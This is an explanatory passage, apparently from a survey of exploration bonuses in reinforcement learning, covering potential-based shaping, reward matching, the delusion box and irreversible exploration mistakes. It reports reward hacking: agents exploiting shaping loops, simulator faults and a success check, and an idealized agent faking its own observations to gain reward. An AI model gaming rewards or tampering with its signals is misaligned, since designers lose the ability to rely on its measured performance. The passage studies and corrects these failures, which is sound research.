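The tie in the last row arises because an agent that plays also learns about the alarm by waiting. It initially assigns a 50% probability to the alarm ringing. After ten chances to ring have passed in silence, it assigns a later ring a probability of about 0.1%. Its average uncertainty shrinks towards zero, so over unlimited time it gains as much information as an agent that inspects.

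A remaining doubt of 0.1% would not matter for many purposes. The criterion counts this doubt as a serious loss because the program must do well in every possible world, however improbable. Choosing play is therefore less harmful in this example than the worst-case error of 1/2 suggests.

In another example, where the loss is larger, four hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities it gives to the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent gets more reward for learning less. Information gain avoids this mistake because it gives a reward of 4 bits for learning all four and 3 bits for learning three.

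Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each one a nonzero probability, a policy that explores strictly better always has higher total information gain. The worst-case error is at most the average error divided by the smallest starting probability. For example, if the least likely world starts at 1 in 100 and the average error is 0.001, the error in any world is at most 0.1. With infinitely many worlds there may be no smallest probability, and the guarantee then needs further conditions.

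The guarantee also requires exact beliefs about a known set of worlds, which a neural network exploring a video game does not have. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always favours better exploration under their criterion, but they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score in general. They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds. In 18 of them, it led to lower errors than a reward for squared changes in belief, with two ties and two losses in the rest. They designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

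### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, when there is a task reward, a designer can add extra rewards to guide learning without changing which policies are best. Forbes and colleagues recall two failures that show why this result was needed. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles. Both had found a loop in which they could keep earning the added reward.

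Potential-based shaping removes the profit from such loops. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term except the last. What remains is

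γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The agent cannot change Φ(s_0), because the episode starts there. If the designer also sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

Suppose a task involves a key, and Φ is 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and dropping it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. If the agent drops the key one step after picking it up, the discounted total is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. Waiting before dropping it doesn't help, since each step holding the key gives a reward of −0.01. With a plain bonus of 1 for every pick-up, however, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever would earn about 50, while reaching the goal might earn 1.

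Without the condition on the end of the episode, an agent that finished after 20 steps holding the key would gain 0.82 from the leftover term, and might carry the key to the end for that reason alone.

Shaping can still speed up learning, because the agent receives 0.99 as soon as it picks up the key instead of waiting until it reaches the goal. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that shaping amounts to starting the agent with better-informed estimates. A misleading potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

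The proof does not show that a learner will find the best policy. Metoyer's need-based reward differed from potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to minus the drive, only in lacking the factor γ. Agents that could reset their needs still failed.

### Making a curiosity bonus repay itself

A curiosity bonus doesn't fit this formula directly. It depends on what the agent has seen before as well as on its current state, and nobody can write down a suitable potential in advance. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way round this. Their method gives the agent its usual intrinsic reward F_n at every step but the last, where it takes everything back:

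F′_last = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) F_n

where the sum runs over all earlier steps. The negative exponent makes up for discounting, so the intrinsic rewards of a whole episode always add up to zero. The agent can still follow them in the short term, because the repayment comes so late that it takes a long time to learn about.

The final deduction can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the first step of a 640-step episode requires a deduction of about 615 on the last. Forbes and colleagues point out that an agent may therefore learn to assign low value to places it reaches late in an episode, even though exploring well often requires going there. Their normalised version subtracts the average intrinsic reward at each step, which keeps the typical final deduction near zero.

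*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the method to generalised reward matching, which takes back each reward exactly once, at any later time. If the delay is ten steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is followed by a penalty of about 1.1. The proof covers rewards that depend only on the agent's past and current actions, such as prediction error and random network distillation. It does not cover most forms of empowerment, which depend on future actions.

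Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in DoorKey, using the count bonus under three settings. Waiting increases the agent's total reward in the second and third settings, but not in the first. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. An agent that never reaches the goal takes 640 steps. The repaid versions are the normalised ones.

| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
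|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Count bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Count bonus, repaid at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Count bonus, repaid after ten steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Count bonus, repaid after one step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

The results fit the calculation well. When waiting is unprofitable, the plain bonus delays the agent by about one step. In the other two settings, it delays agents by more than 20 steps, and taking the bonus back after one or ten steps removes nearly all of this delay. Taking it back at the end does less, perhaps because the agents had not yet learned that they would lose it. The authors measured variation between 16 parallel games, not between repeated training runs, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

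Without normalisation, agents that had the bonus subtracted at the end never learned the task in the two harder settings.

Forbes and colleagues also trained agents to walk along a cliff to a goal, using random network distillation as the bonus. The plain bonus distracted the agents so much that they did not reach the goal. Agents given a normalised bonus that was subtracted later did as well as agents without a bonus. The researchers chose a task too small to need exploration, so this result shows that subtracting the bonus later can make a harmful bonus harmless. On a cliff 50 tiles long, where exploration was harder, agents with the subtracted bonus scored higher than agents without a bonus, but no agent settled on a reliable policy.

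### A wider test in MiniGrid

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested reward matching more broadly and examined agents' behaviour as well as their scores. They used three intrinsic rewards: a count bonus, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and a reward for choosing actions unpredictably. Each agent trained either with no intrinsic reward or with one of these three, with or without matching. They ran each combination ten times on each of five maps. Agents could learn most of the maps without an intrinsic reward, which gave the researchers ordinary behaviour for comparison.

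Matching had mixed effects on success:

- In the small DoorKey map, agents without an intrinsic reward failed in two of ten runs. The count bonus led to the fastest learning, and matching slowed it down.
- In FourRooms, where the agent and the goal start in random places, nearly every intrinsic reward lowered the score, with or without matching.
- In a map with a red and a blue door, the plain count bonus led to success in all ten runs and the matched one in seven.
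- In the large DoorKey map, only agents with a count bonus ever learned the task. They succeeded in four runs with the plain bonus and in six with the matched one.

With ten runs each, chance could explain the differences on the last two maps.

The researchers measured changes in behaviour by comparing how often each agent visited each tile with how often an agent without intrinsic reward visited it. The resulting score runs from 0 for identical visits to 2 for no overlap. If matching stopped intrinsic rewards from altering behaviour, matched agents should have scored closer to 0 than unmatched agents. They did in only 5 of 12 comparisons, and scored further from 0 in the other 7.

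This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the best policies, not the ones that training reaches. The score is also only a rough measure of harm, because two agents can reach a goal equally fast by different routes, and the agents used for comparison did not always learn the task themselves. Still, a designer who uses matching cannot assume that an agent will behave as if it had never received the intrinsic reward.

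Most studies of intrinsic rewards report only scores, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues know of only a few that check how the rewards affect behaviour. Burda and colleagues watched their agent play and discovered its habit of dancing around skulls.

### Potentials over knowledge

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) applies the same formula to what the agent knows. It treats learning as a decision problem whose state includes the agent's knowledge, so a potential can depend on that knowledge, for example the number of bits the agent has learned about its world.

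Watching random channels leaves such a potential unchanged. An agent that has 10 bits of information and learns nothing new in a step earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, while one that goes from 10 to 11 bits earns 0.89. The agent therefore earns more by learning than by watching noise. Lidayan and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind resist reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning if the potential has a limit and never decreases. They tested one in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In larger worlds, measuring what a neural network has learned is difficult, the same problem that led researchers to approximate information gain with ensembles.

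### Fading and constraining the bonus

A simpler way to protect the task is to lower the bonus's weight step by step to zero, as a method called PIES does, so that the last part of training uses the task reward alone. The designer has to guess when the agent will no longer need the bonus. If the bonus fades before the agent has found the task reward, the agent has to search for that reward without help, as in the combination lock. If it fades late, the agent may have spent most of its training on the wrong behaviour.

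Chen, Hong, Pajarinen and Agrawal (2022) instead adjust the bonus's weight according to task performance. Their method maximizes the combined reward while requiring the policy to do as well on the task as a policy trained for the task alone. The weight falls when the bonus lowers the task score and rises when exploration helps. The designer no longer has to choose a schedule, and the bonus can return if the agent needs it again. Forbes and colleagues object that the method needs extra networks and settings and does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

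Such a constraint also does little at the start of a task with sparse rewards. Until the agent or the policy it is compared with finds the goal, both score zero, so an agent watching a noisy television does no worse than the other policy. The constraint begins to work once the agent has found some task reward, but by then the agent has solved the hardest part of exploration.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a more selective correction. The method estimates the task return and the intrinsic return that would follow each action, and alters the intrinsic reward only when that reward would change which action looks best. The paper reports better results in Montezuma's Revenge than with the uncorrected intrinsic reward or with earlier methods that preserve the best policies. It also reports that those earlier methods fail when rewards are extremely sparse.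 The correction depends on accurate estimates, though, and an agent that has never received a task reward has little basis for estimating its task return.

### When there is no task reward to protect

All these corrections require a correct task reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere, potential-based shaping gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s_0). The guarantee still holds, but it rules out no policy because every policy is optimal. A matched curiosity bonus adds up to zero, a faded bonus leaves the agent with no reward to learn from, and a constraint on task performance is always satisfied. The remedies therefore do not prevent unintended strategies in agents that train on curiosity alone, such as SelMo's robot arm.

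Shaping does not correct a flawed task reward. It preserves the best policies under the task reward as written, so it would also preserve any advantage of a trick such as the hallucinated oracle in NetHack.

Without a task reward, designers can try to improve the intrinsic reward, for example by subtracting the noise that a model predicts. They can also change the environment. Belikov proposes giving agents limited resources such as energy, so that habits like watching a television cannot continue indefinitely. He presents this as a future experiment, and the designer would still have to decide what uses energy and what restores it.

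### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Most of these failures waste time, but exploration can also do permanent damage, even when the reward is correct in the long run.

Suppose an agent doesn't know what a button does and presses it at step t with probability 1/t, starting at step 2. The chance that it has not pressed the button by step T is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

After a thousand steps, only one such agent in a thousand has not pressed the button. If the button is fatal, almost all of them are dead. If the probability falls faster, as 1/t², half of the agents never press it. That half survives if the button is fatal, but never finds out whether it would have made them rich.

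Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a formal version of this dilemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). An agent is asymptotically optimal if, given enough time, it does almost as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. They show that an agent guaranteed to achieve this in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

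This is because there is always some computable world in which an action the agent has neglected leads to a much larger reward. To do well in that world too, the agent has to keep trying everything, including actions that would destroy it. A destroyed agent still meets the definition, because it does as well as any agent could from that position.

The theorem assumes that the agent can never settle into near-maximum rewards in the true environment, because it would then have nothing better to look for. It also gives no bound on how long destruction takes. No agent trained with PPO has a guarantee covering every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't predict what such agents will do. It does show that this guarantee is the wrong one to ask for in a dangerous world. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which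 is true in a game that restarts but not for a robot that has broken.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a mentor should do the exploring. Their agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and it aims only to match the mentor's performance. This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but it may leave good strategies undiscovered if the mentor never tries them.

An agent rewarded for information still needs such caution. Suppose a wire is live with probability 1/2. Touching it gives the agent 1 bit of information, whether the wire is live, but destroys the agent if it is. An agent with a lot left to learn elsewhere can expect to learn more by leaving the wire for later, because being destroyed would end its learning. Once it has learned everything else, touching the wire puts no further reward at risk. Rewarding empowerment, a measure of the agent's control, might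 help, because empowerment is zero once the agent is destroyed. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) notes that no earlier work known to its authors had combined empowerment with novelty or information gain in one agent's reward.

Viteri and colleagues give a harmless example of the same difficulty. An agent can read either of two hidden bits, but the other is then lost forever. No reward can make it learn both, so the designer has to decide which bit matters more.

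### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau consider a different danger in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They give an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent whose reward arrives through its senses can set the box to always show the highest reward. An agent that checks its goal by observation can make the goal appear achieved. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can make its observations constant, and therefore easy to predict, as they would be in a dark room.

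Ring and Orseau argue that only a knowledge-seeking agent, which is rewarded for ruling out false theories about its world, has no reason to use the box. It gains 1 bit by looking at a coin whose side it doesn't know, but gains nothing if it has programmed the box to show heads, because it already knows what it will see. By covering its senses, it also misses whatever it could have learned by looking.

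Their agents are idealized, with unlimited computing power, so the argument is about incentives rather than any existing system. The argument also depends on rewarding knowledge rather than surprise. In a random world, an agent rewarded for surprisal could set the box to show static. According to Viteri and colleagues, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2013 that such an agent is attracted to noise. An approximate measure of knowledge may also bring the problem back, since agents using ensembles that should have ignored noise were trapped by varied pictures.

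An agent rewarded only for gaining knowledge also has no incentive to do what people want, and it would still touch the wire eventually.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues divide unintended strategies into two groups. In the first, the agent literally satisfies its training signal without doing the task as intended. In the second, it breaks a constraint the designers thought the environment imposed.

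The football robot belongs to the first group, because the ball and pitch worked properly and a better reward would have solved the problem. Hide-and-seek's box surfing belongs to the second, because it relied on a simulator fault that no change to an exploration bonus would have repaired. The hallucinated oracle is harder to place, because hallucination is a normal part of NetHack and the fault was in the check for success. Dharna and colleagues accept that their categories overlap.

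The remedy depends on whether the problem comes from the added reward or the environment. Shaping and matching correct an added reward that changes the best policy, but if the environment has a fault, designers need to repair the simulator or add a rule against using the fault. Removing the exploration bonus may hide the fault for a while, because a less capable agent is less likely to find it.

The collection contains 26 accounts, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come directly from the scientists involved, and the others come from publications and interviews. Because the collection mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, it is good evidence that such strategies can appear in many kinds of machine learning without anyone looking for them.

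Dharna and colleagues go further and say the accounts show that unexpected behaviour is common. A collection of anecdotes cannot establish this, because nobody knows how many training runs it was drawn from. Twenty-six surprises would be a rate of 2.6% in a thousand runs but 0.0026% in a million. The collection is also biased towards good stories, since a researcher is more likely to remember an agent that drugged itself than one that failed. Researchers may also have missed other cases because they checked only the score.
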